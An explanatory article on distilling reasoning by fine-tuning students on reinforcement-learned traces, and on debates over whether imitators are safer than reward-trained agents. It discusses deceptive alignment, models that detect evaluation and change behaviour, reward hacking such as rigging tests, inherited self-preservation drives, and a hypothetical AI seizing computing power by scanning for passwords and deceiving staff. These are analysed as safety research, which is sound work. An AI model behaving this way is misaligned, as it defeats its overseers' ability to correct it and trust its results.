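# Distilling Reasoning into Models by Supervised Fine-Tuning on Reinforcement-Learned Traces

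## How reasoning traces are made and copied

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, to solve problems step by step by imitating the reasoning traces of another, the teacher. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Most teachers learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a model learns to do more of what led to high-scoring results. The student learns to predict the teacher's text, as it would any other text, and never receives a score.

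The technique became standard practice in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models trained on traces from R1's development. Other developers have since mixed imitation and reinforcement learning in various proportions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two models that differ in just this way: Phi-4-reasoning learned from curated traces, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus also went through a round of reinforcement learning.

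### Predicting text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a large body of text, which was 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1. The result is a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

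Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with the same exercise on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a question $x$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the example's next token given the question and all earlier tokens in the example. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training corrects the model most where the example differs most from what the model would have written.

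This formula doesn't account for whether the response is correct. A fluent wrong solution trains the model in the same way as a right one, so the quality of the result depends on who chose the examples and how. The model also learns only to continue the example's text, whereas in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes. Specialists call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the main limitations of fine-tuning on a teacher's output.

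### Scoring whole attempts

In outcome-based reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores the final result of each, and an update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the others. The resulting number is the attempt's advantage:

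$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers that of the tokens in the others. Further terms in the formula limit how much one update can change the model and penalise it for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

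Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For example, one success in sixteen attempts earns an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice that of one success in four. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

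The score also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a muddled detour in a correct solution more likely, along with the decisive step, and makes sound algebra in a failed attempt less likely. It takes a great many attempts to separate the habits that tend to precede right answers from those that merely happened to be there.

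Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both change the log-probabilities of tokens in a piece of text. SFT uses text from another source and gives every token the same positive weight. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own text and a weight that can be negative, so it directly corrects mistakes the model makes.

### How R1-Zero came to check its own work

The clearest case of long reasoning arising under this kind of training is R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped fine-tuning on worked examples. It gave the model a short instruction to reason first and then answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result, which a program checked against the reference answer or by running tests on code, and to putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers.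 The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Some attempts ran longer than others, went back over a calculation or tried a second approach. Where such attempts were correct more often than the others, the update strengthened everything in them, including the rechecking. Over 10,400 steps the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait", nearly absent at first, surged after step 8,000, and the researchers called one passage in which the model stopped to re-evaluate its solution an "aha moment".

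Researchers dispute how much of this behaviour reinforcement learning created. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already produced phrases of self-correction, such as "wait", before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) likewise reports that models show reflection consistently during pre-training. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper offers a likely reason, reporting that the base model's web data contained a good deal of reasoning text, including many answers written by OpenAI's models. Longer responses are also not a reliable sign of more reasoning. GRPO, as Liu and colleagues analyse it, divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and so encourages them. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, when both length and accuracy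 jumped. Liu and colleagues found, too, that responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on the vocabulary, tracing the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from base models without the word, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Kou, Hou and colleagues also taught a small model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 traces full of it. Then 400 steps of reinforcement learning removed the word completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, against R1-Zero's 671 billion, and counting a word does not measure the behaviour behind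 it. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that better reasoning requires words like "wait", or that their presence proves much about how a model acquired its ability.

### Copying the traces

A student model learns to write words like "wait" directly from its training data. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned on traces, all built from base models that did not use "wait", and found that 13 wrote it regularly. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the word's frequency rose from fewer than 0.01 to 3.25 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The one exception, a model from Nvidia, began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

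The traces that DeepSeek's student models copied differed from R1-Zero's raw output. To make R1 more pleasant to read, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. R1's training began with a few thousand of these examples, followed by a round of reinforcement learning. R1 wrote "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns in its paper that these vivid patterns primarily reflect the company's engineering and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. A student model that writes "Hmm, let me check that" is therefore reproducing a style that people partly designed.

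DeepSeek sampled many solutions to each of a large set of problems from the model at that stage and kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. When a simple rule could not check an answer, another language model compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added some 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other topics. The combined examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes over this data, using the ordinary SFT loss. During this training, the student models generated no solutions of their own for a checker to grade.

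An older form of distillation transfers more than text. At every position the teacher has a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a student can learn to match the whole list. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given stretch of preceding text $s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_\theta) = \sum_a p_T(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_T(a \mid s)}{q_\theta(a \mid s)},$$

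where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $q_\theta$ the student's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. Say that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and "but" 0.1. A student that matches probabilities learns all three figures. A student that trains on a written trace sees only the token that the teacher happened to draw, perhaps "wait", and treats it as the single right continuation.

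*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT update, averaged over the tokens that the teacher might draw, equals the update that reduces this divergence. Fine-tuning on sampled traces therefore estimates the update from matching the teacher's full probabilities. The estimate is noisy because a long stretch of reasoning almost never recurs word for word, so the student usually gets only one sampled token from each list of probabilities. Rejection sampling also changes the target. With failed traces removed, the student learns to approximate how the teacher writes when it succeeds.

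Developers mostly accept the noise for practical reasons. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that companies selling access to closed models often return only text and withhold the scores needed to compute the probabilities. Comparing two models token by token is also awkward when they split text into different tokens. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a teacher and student from the same family. A student can train on plain text from any model, whatever tokens that model uses. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

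### Skill, standing goals and reward hacking

Calling a distilled model "goal-directed" can mean either of two things. The first is that it has goal-directed skill, the ability to work competently towards whatever goal the situation sets. A taxi driver uses this kind of skill to find a good route to any address a passenger names, and has no stake in which address it is. The second is that the model has a standing goal, which it pursues across situations whether or not anyone has asked it to. Someone with a standing goal of buying a house might work extra shifts, decline dinners and choose cheaper holidays to save for it.

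Researchers have found skill easier to measure, because the tester supplies the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Its score compares a model's result with what the model would achieve by acting at random (a score of 0) and by making full use of the abilities it shows on separate parts of the task (a score of 1). In one test, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an imprecise instrument. If random choices gave 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities gave 19, and the model managed 18, it would score 0.75. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can therefore outscore a strong one that stops measuring too early. Most of the eight models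 the team tested in spring 2025, all since superseded, fell short of full use on at least some tasks. The score doesn't directly measure standing goals, since a model could score 1 on every task and pursue nothing once the task is over.

Reward hacking is obtaining a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For example, a program can pass its tests by recognising the test cases and printing the expected outputs, without solving the problem. DeepSeek encountered a milder form while training R1. It used a second model to rate helpfulness on open-ended requests, where no rule can check the answer, and as training went on the ratings rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It also preferred rule-based checks in mathematics and code because they are harder to fool.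 But these checks test only the result, so a trace that reaches the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut can earn the reward and pass the later filter for correct answers.

Three questions about students trained in this way remain open to argument. The first is whether copying traces gives them the teacher's ability to solve new problems or mainly its style. The second is whether they acquire only goal-directed skill, or also a tendency to cheat and any standing goals the teacher may have. The third is whether the method removes the need for reinforcement learning, especially for agents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback.

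## The case that imitators are safer than reward-trained agents

People who think imitation is less dangerous than reinforcement learning usually begin with the point that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the score, including behaviour nobody foresaw, while imitation strengthens only what resembles the examples. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call training consequence-invariant if its updates depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so that the effects of the model's outputs on the world never feed back into it. Such training gives no direct advantage to a model that steers events. They argue that a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that few of the possible predictors would do so by accident. SFT on a finished set of traces is consequence-invariant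 with respect to the student's outputs, although the teacher's training was not.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument

The fullest defence of imitation comes from Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider a very capable model that has learned to imitate humans. They argue in four steps that it would very probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction:

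1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

On this account, an imitator becomes safer as it becomes more capable, because it matches human behaviour more closely. A more capable reinforcement learner finds more ways to raise its reward, some of which may involve removing human control over it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from imitation has to explain, step by step, how a process that pushes towards human-like behaviour leads to behaviour so unlike a human's. Their claim covers only extinction, and a faithful imitator could still lie or steal, as people do.

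No human has ever controlled humanity, but this may reflect a lack of means more than a lack of desire. Matthew Barnett raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where an earlier version of the paper appeared in 2024. Since nobody has had that power, history holds no evidence of what people would do with it. Vasco Grilo (2024), who had posted the paper there, replied that a typical person with 10 million dollars would not run great risks to turn it into 10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this restraint. Barnett expected that at least a tenth of people would take the 10 trillion without broad consent if they could. He still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because imitators would not become powerful enough to take control. For a model with roughly human abilities, past human behaviour is still good evidence. For a much more capable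 one, Cohen and Hutter's argument rests mainly on the claim that few people would want humanity gone.

### Planners inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Most of these describe some part of the model taking over its behaviour for that part's own ends. In the rational subroutine argument, which they draw from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, people plan, so a model that can simulate them must contain something that plans, and this component will discover that control over humans serves its ends. The argument is related to the broader view that capability implies goal-directedness.

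Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the kind of planning humans do, which is fairly good, a bit lazy, and does not extend to seizing every available resource. They also point out that a planning component takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money, the component returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. For its output to be dangerous in itself, the component would have to plan over the contents of the memory of the computer it runs on, which simulating a human does not require.

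This argument is a good reply to the fear that a predictive model contains a hidden planner that could do more than predict. It is less reassuring about an agent with tools, because a program carries out the plans the model writes. Safety then depends on which goals and methods the model has learned to imitate.

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model with its own goal behaves well during training so that training doesn't change the goal, then pursues it after release. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019 with examples from reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter make the corresponding argument for imitators. Part of the network would be a planner that correctly believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its outputs after release affect the world. The planner would therefore imitate people well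 until release.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that a planner inside an imitator would form these beliefs. Training favours such a component only to the extent that it helps predict the next human action, and events after the current calculation don't matter to that task. They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. Some other part of the network must already work out what a human would do, so during training the planner merely approves the answer, which takes no planning. Each update would tend to replace the planner with a constant or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated if the same parameters both predict the human and run the planner.

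Reasoning traces could weaken both replies. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If a teacher's traces include such reasoning, the student's training data contain the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter expect an imitator to lack. Reproducing that reasoning also lowers the student's loss, so updates would strengthen it rather than gradually remove it.

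### A bound on unlikely events

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator imitates well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already designed an imitator and proved something of this kind about it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator works in an environment that never resets, so a single early mistake can change everything that follows, as it can for a driver with only one car.

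The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the demonstrator acts in each situation. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the imitator updates the weights whenever it observes the demonstrator acting. At each step it keeps a set $\Pi^\alpha_h$ of leading hypotheses, where $h$ is the history so far and a smaller value of the setting $\alpha$ keeps more of them. It then gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it:

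$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha_h} \pi'(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^{i}(a \mid h).$$

When the hypotheses differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability $\theta(h)$, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator takes the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and queries the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. It never chooses the third action itself, because one of the hypotheses still under consideration gives that action a probability of 0.

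The main result is that an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays boundedly unlikely with the imitator in charge. Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps, such as a crash, and let $P_{\text{dem}}(B)$ be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Let $E$ be the condition that the demonstrator's true policy never drops out of the leading set. Then

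$$P_{\text{im}}(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ the prior weight of the true policy. Condition $E$ holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Queries also become rarer over time, although they need not stop altogether.

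The bound approaches zero as $P_{\text{dem}}(B)$ does, but very slowly. Squaring a tiny probability cuts the bound only about eightfold. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated imitator of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, with $\alpha$ set at $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps it queried the agent 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. With those values and equal prior weights, however, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 1 in $10^{2.7 \times 10^{19}}$. The theorem shows that a guarantee is possible in principle, but the small simulation is better evidence that the method can work.

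Ordinary SFT lacks most of what the proof requires:

| Condition of the theorem | Ordinary SFT on traces |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator's true policy is among the imitator's hypotheses | Doubtful, since a student with a few billion parameters probably cannot represent a teacher with hundreds of billions exactly |
| The designers set $\alpha$ well below the true policy's prior weight, which they must estimate | Absent, since SFT produces one set of parameters and no weighted list of hypotheses |
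| The imitator acts only on the lowest probability among the leading hypotheses | Absent, since the student's probabilities always add up to 1 and it writes something even when the traces give little guidance |
| The demonstrator remains available to answer queries | Absent, since the student trains on finished traces and then works alone |
| The environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it | Often true, though people and other systems may treat a student differently from its teacher |

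The missing queries matter most in unfamiliar situations, where the 2022 imitator would hand over control but a distilled student has to produce an answer anyway. On-policy distillation reduces this difference during training, but after deployment the teacher does not take over from the student when its uncertainty is high.

### When the demonstrator learned from rewards

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about imitating humans, but a reasoning student imitates a reward-trained model like R1. No reward-trained model has taken control of humanity either, but these models have existed for only a few years, and none has clearly had the means. Barnett's distinction between inability and unwillingness therefore matters more here. No one knows whether such a model would share the human aversion to extinction, and Cohen and Hutter themselves regard long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning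 as the serious extinction risk. The steps about faithful imitation still hold, but they now support only the conclusion that a good student will be about as safe as its teacher.

If a teacher rigs the tests in 5% of its programming attempts, a perfect imitator will do so in 5% of its own. Experiments are needed to find out how often real students inherit cheating. A teacher that sometimes rigs tests may still be safe to copy with respect to a more serious act that it would never commit, but it is hard to establish that it would never commit it. Three thousand trials without an incident show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

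Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument they take from the AI researcher David Krueger. An imitator might learn from human examples to "achieve X in the best possible way", because this is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", and later apply that rule without human limits. Cohen and Hutter answer that a capable model could easily tell human plans from optimal ones, and that nobody could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions because people cannot recognise them. In mathematics and programming, though, developers can recognise correct results, and DeepSeek kept only traces that led to them. A rule like "do whatever produces an accepted answer" fits such data better than it fits ordinary human writing. Still, the traces show a model solving problems, and nothing in them resembles seizing resources to make sure of the answer. Filtering therefore makes Krueger's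 argument somewhat stronger as an explanation of how shortcuts spread through distillation, but much less so as an explanation of why a distilled model might seek power.

Human text may itself be a source of unwanted goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat imitation of humans as a second route to misalignment and self-preservation, alongside reward maximisation. They consider it plausible that models absorb human drives from human writing, and that rewards based on evaluators' preferences then amplify the problem. This is consistent with the argument Michael Cohen made with Hutter, because a human-like wish to survive need not lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that would learn from records of the form "someone claimed x", so that it treats other people's goals as facts to explain. Distillation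 trains a student to produce the teacher's words as its own, so their safety case does not apply to it, even though SFT is consequence-invariant for the student.

### Reinforcement learning kept close to an imitator

Many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning and add a penalty for drifting away from the imitator. This might seem to combine the safety of the one with the performance of the other. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, with a strength $\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades reward $R$ against this penalty:

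$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta}.$$

Training can make an improbable response common, as long as the starting model gives it a probability above zero. For example, if a bizarre response has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0, its probability rises to about 2% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 99.8% with $\beta = 0.05$. The protection therefore depends on the starting model giving bad behaviour a low enough probability.

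Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator is not reliable for this. One reason is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to actions the demonstrator takes, but only lightly for giving a little probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. If humans never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, the divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that also takes the action 1% of the time has a divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the humans.

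More data does not solve the problem. Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator $\xi$ that weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and prefers shorter ones. Let $K$ stand for the length of the shortest program that specifies something, $U$ for the total reward, and $E$ this time for a kind of event that has never happened before. Once $E$ occurs, some policy $\pi$ achieves any chosen level of reward $v$ below the maximum while satisfying, apart from a factor that depends on the units,

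$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d,$$

where $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far and $d$ is a small constant. The proof pairs every hypothesis about human behaviour with a double that matches it until $E$ happens and then pursues reward. Past data cannot separate the two, because $E$ has never occurred. If the double takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, the imitator must leave it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. With a $\Delta$ of 20, that is about one part in a million. The agent can wait for the event, pay a one-off penalty of about 20 bits to switch to the double's behaviour, and pay almost nothing after that.

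The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. With more data, more of the simplest events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

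Cohen and colleagues also tried a practical version with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released language model. The agent wrote a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation, the unmodified model wrote a pupil's, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the pupil's replies. For each conversation of 256 tokens, the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the unmodified model predicted further silence. A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the unmodified model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would keep silent after a line such as "I didn't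 want to bother you." GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the unmodified model's conversations above those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on a behaviour being simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence earned a high reward but was simple for other reasons. The theorem also concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Both results still show that an imitator leaves some probability on things its demonstrator would never do, and that reinforcement learning can find them.

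As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring drift from the cautious imitator of 2022. As long as the true policy stays in its leading set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator faithfully for a large model, and it would still need a person available to help.

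If an imitator has no reward stage, its unlikely behaviours generally stay unlikely, because no process searches for them. The safety case for imitation is therefore stronger for students like DeepSeek's, which only copied traces, than for a model like Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

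## The case that capable students are goal-directed however they are trained

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that a model able to do original research must choose its actions for their consequences, however its developers trained it. Research keeps running into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a model has to choose actions this way to get past them. Gillen had once told an audience that reinforcement learning is what makes a language model dangerous, and that imitation with a little fine-tuning could produce helpers that were both safe and superhuman. That now seems wrong to Gillen, who had assumed that models able to do original research would be like the models of the time, which were useful and showed little sign of pursuing goals.

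The argument is about how much the training method reveals once a model's capability is known. Let $C$ mean that a model can do original research and $G$ that it has goal-directed skill. Gillen's claim amounts to

$$P(G \mid C, \text{RL}) \approx P(G \mid C, \text{SFT}) \approx 1.$$

Reinforcement learning may well make goal-directedness more common among models in general. But if we already know that a model is capable, its training method adds no information about whether it is goal-directed. Similarly, having had a swimming coach is evidence that someone can swim, but it adds nothing if we already know that they swam the English Channel.

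Gillen accepts part of Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation, agreeing that a true simulation of a person would share that person's goals. But developers are not trying to build such a simulation, and Gillen expects they never will, because keeping it faithful in unfamiliar situations would sacrifice too much competence.

### Why hard problems call for planning

The longer version of the argument is in Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen's *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concerns tasks on the scale of curing cancer, where very few possible sequences of actions succeed and the obstacles are varied and new. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, so the only way to set such a task is to describe the result and leave the AI to work out how to reach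 it.

Barnett and Gillen argue that no model could memorise a response to every obstacle it might meet on such a task. Working out responses in advance would take an enormous amount of computation, most of it wasted on obstacles that never arise, and would still fail when a new kind of obstacle appeared. A model needs less computation and is more reliable if it stores the desired result and looks for a way to reach it when an obstacle comes up.

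As a game gets more complex, it becomes harder to write rules for every step, but the goal can stay simple to describe. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a player who follows a few fixed rules never loses. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, which makes nearly 3 quadrillion sequences of ten moves. Rules for each step become unmanageable, while the goal, checkmate, still has a short description. With limited computing time, the best method is usually a mixture in which rules of thumb judge the intermediate positions and a search chooses between them. Nobody knows how complex a task has to be before a language model needs such a search, so this argument can't be used to tell which students have reached that point.

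Barnett and Gillen also give a definition of a goal about outcomes. Let $a$ stand for a system's early actions, $s$ for the later state of the world and $g$ for whether the system achieved the goal. The goal concerns outcomes if

$$I(a; g \mid s) \le \epsilon,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once an observer knows the final state, the route there says almost nothing more about success. "Produce a program that works" is a goal of this kind. A constraint such as "never edit the test files" is the reverse, because an observer who knows the steps learns nothing more about compliance from the final state.

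Barnett and Gillen argue that a student can't do hard tasks only by following steps it has learned, because it has no example to follow when it meets a new obstacle. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that SFT, which compares every step with an example, teaches a student to follow steps without teaching it to pursue results.

Barnett and Gillen limit their conclusion to such tasks. They say that a system can be both safe and good at easier work, such as writing relatively simple code. They also noted in January 2024 that GPT-4 often failed when it met obstacles unlike its training data. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the premise of high capability is less hypothetical. But a student with 1.5 billion parameters that does well on competition mathematics may still be doing only the easier kind of work. One commenter in Gillen's thread proposed staying close to human level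 and running vast numbers of assistants on safety research. Gillen replied that assistants able to direct research would have goals of their own, while less able ones would depend on human research leaders, who are scarce.

Part of the claim is true by definition, since Gillen calls an algorithm goal-directed if it keeps a system on course despite new obstacles. The claim is testable only if goal-directedness is measured separately from capability. If a student trained only on traces and a model trained on rewards solve unfamiliar problems equally often, they should also score about the same on tests such as the block-stacking one described earlier. A much lower score for the student would count against Gillen's claim. A student that can solve only problems like those in its traces is not evidence either way, because it lacks the capability the argument assumes.

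### Whether skill becomes a standing goal

Matt MacDermott replied in the thread that high capability seems to imply goal-directed skill but not a standing goal, which he considers far more obviously dangerous. What a capable system works towards, if anything, may depend on the context. If he is right that capability doesn't imply a standing goal, the formula above holds only for skill. Two equally capable models could then differ in whether they have a standing goal because of how developers trained them, and copying traces might still be safer.

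Gillen partly agreed but called context-dependent goals unstable. Someone who chases ice cream whenever it comes into view does worse at everything else, notices this and tries to stop. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays because they don't care about money that day will regret it on Wednesday. Competent research needs some long-term goals, and these give a system a reason to merge its conflicting goals or remove them. Gillen conceded that this pressure varies in strength and that it is unclear how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

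Other commenters disagreed about how strongly a capable system would steer events. One argued that excellent research might require the ability to think in a goal-directed way, but not the habit of directing everything toward a single goal. Another replied that a system is useful for difficult work only if it can steer events strongly, and that if its goal on one occasion is incompatible with human survival, it doesn't help that the system has other goals on other occasions.

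The examples of instability involve people who remember what they did and can change their habits. A student with fixed parameters that starts each conversation afresh can do neither. Gillen also expects pressure towards consistency during training. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could create this pressure, because attempts that drift off task tend to score worse. SFT does not, because a student that imitates its teacher accurately also copies its lapses, though it inherits whatever consistency the teacher's training produced. The instability argument is therefore strongest for agents that keep notes between tasks or continue learning after release, and weak for a student that answers one question at a time.

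Long trials of students with memory would help to settle this. Gillen's view would gain support if students trained only on traces began rewriting their notes or plans to serve one aim across unrelated tasks, and did so more as they became more capable. The evidence would favour MacDermott's view if very capable students kept changing their aims to match each new instruction, even over long runs.

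### How far planning spreads

The two continued their argument in a dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, about an AI that runs short of computing power during a six-month research project. It could try to get into a server full of specialised chips by scanning files for passwords or sending deceptive messages to staff. MacDermott imagined that this AI had learned by imitating people. It would combine human tactics in new ways, but the idea of seizing chips might not arise if it never appeared in the training data. The AI could know how people break into servers without using that knowledge to plan.

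Gillen answered that research constantly requires noticing what is missing and finding a way to get it. A model that has done this in thousands of situations would probably also do it when it lacked computing power. Gillen's central claim was that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ from the training data more than stealing chips does. MacDermott had no immediate refutation, but later pointed out that models can sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Skills might similarly be available in one setting but not another. Gillen replied that general procedures for finding missing things depend much less on the subject than facts do.

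MacDermott also challenged the assumption that more capable systems must do more planning. A chess program that has learned to judge positions very well beats one that judges them by crude rules, even though both search through moves in the same way. Capability may come largely from storing more useful habits. Gillen didn't deny the value of stored habits but thought they help least when an obstacle is new.

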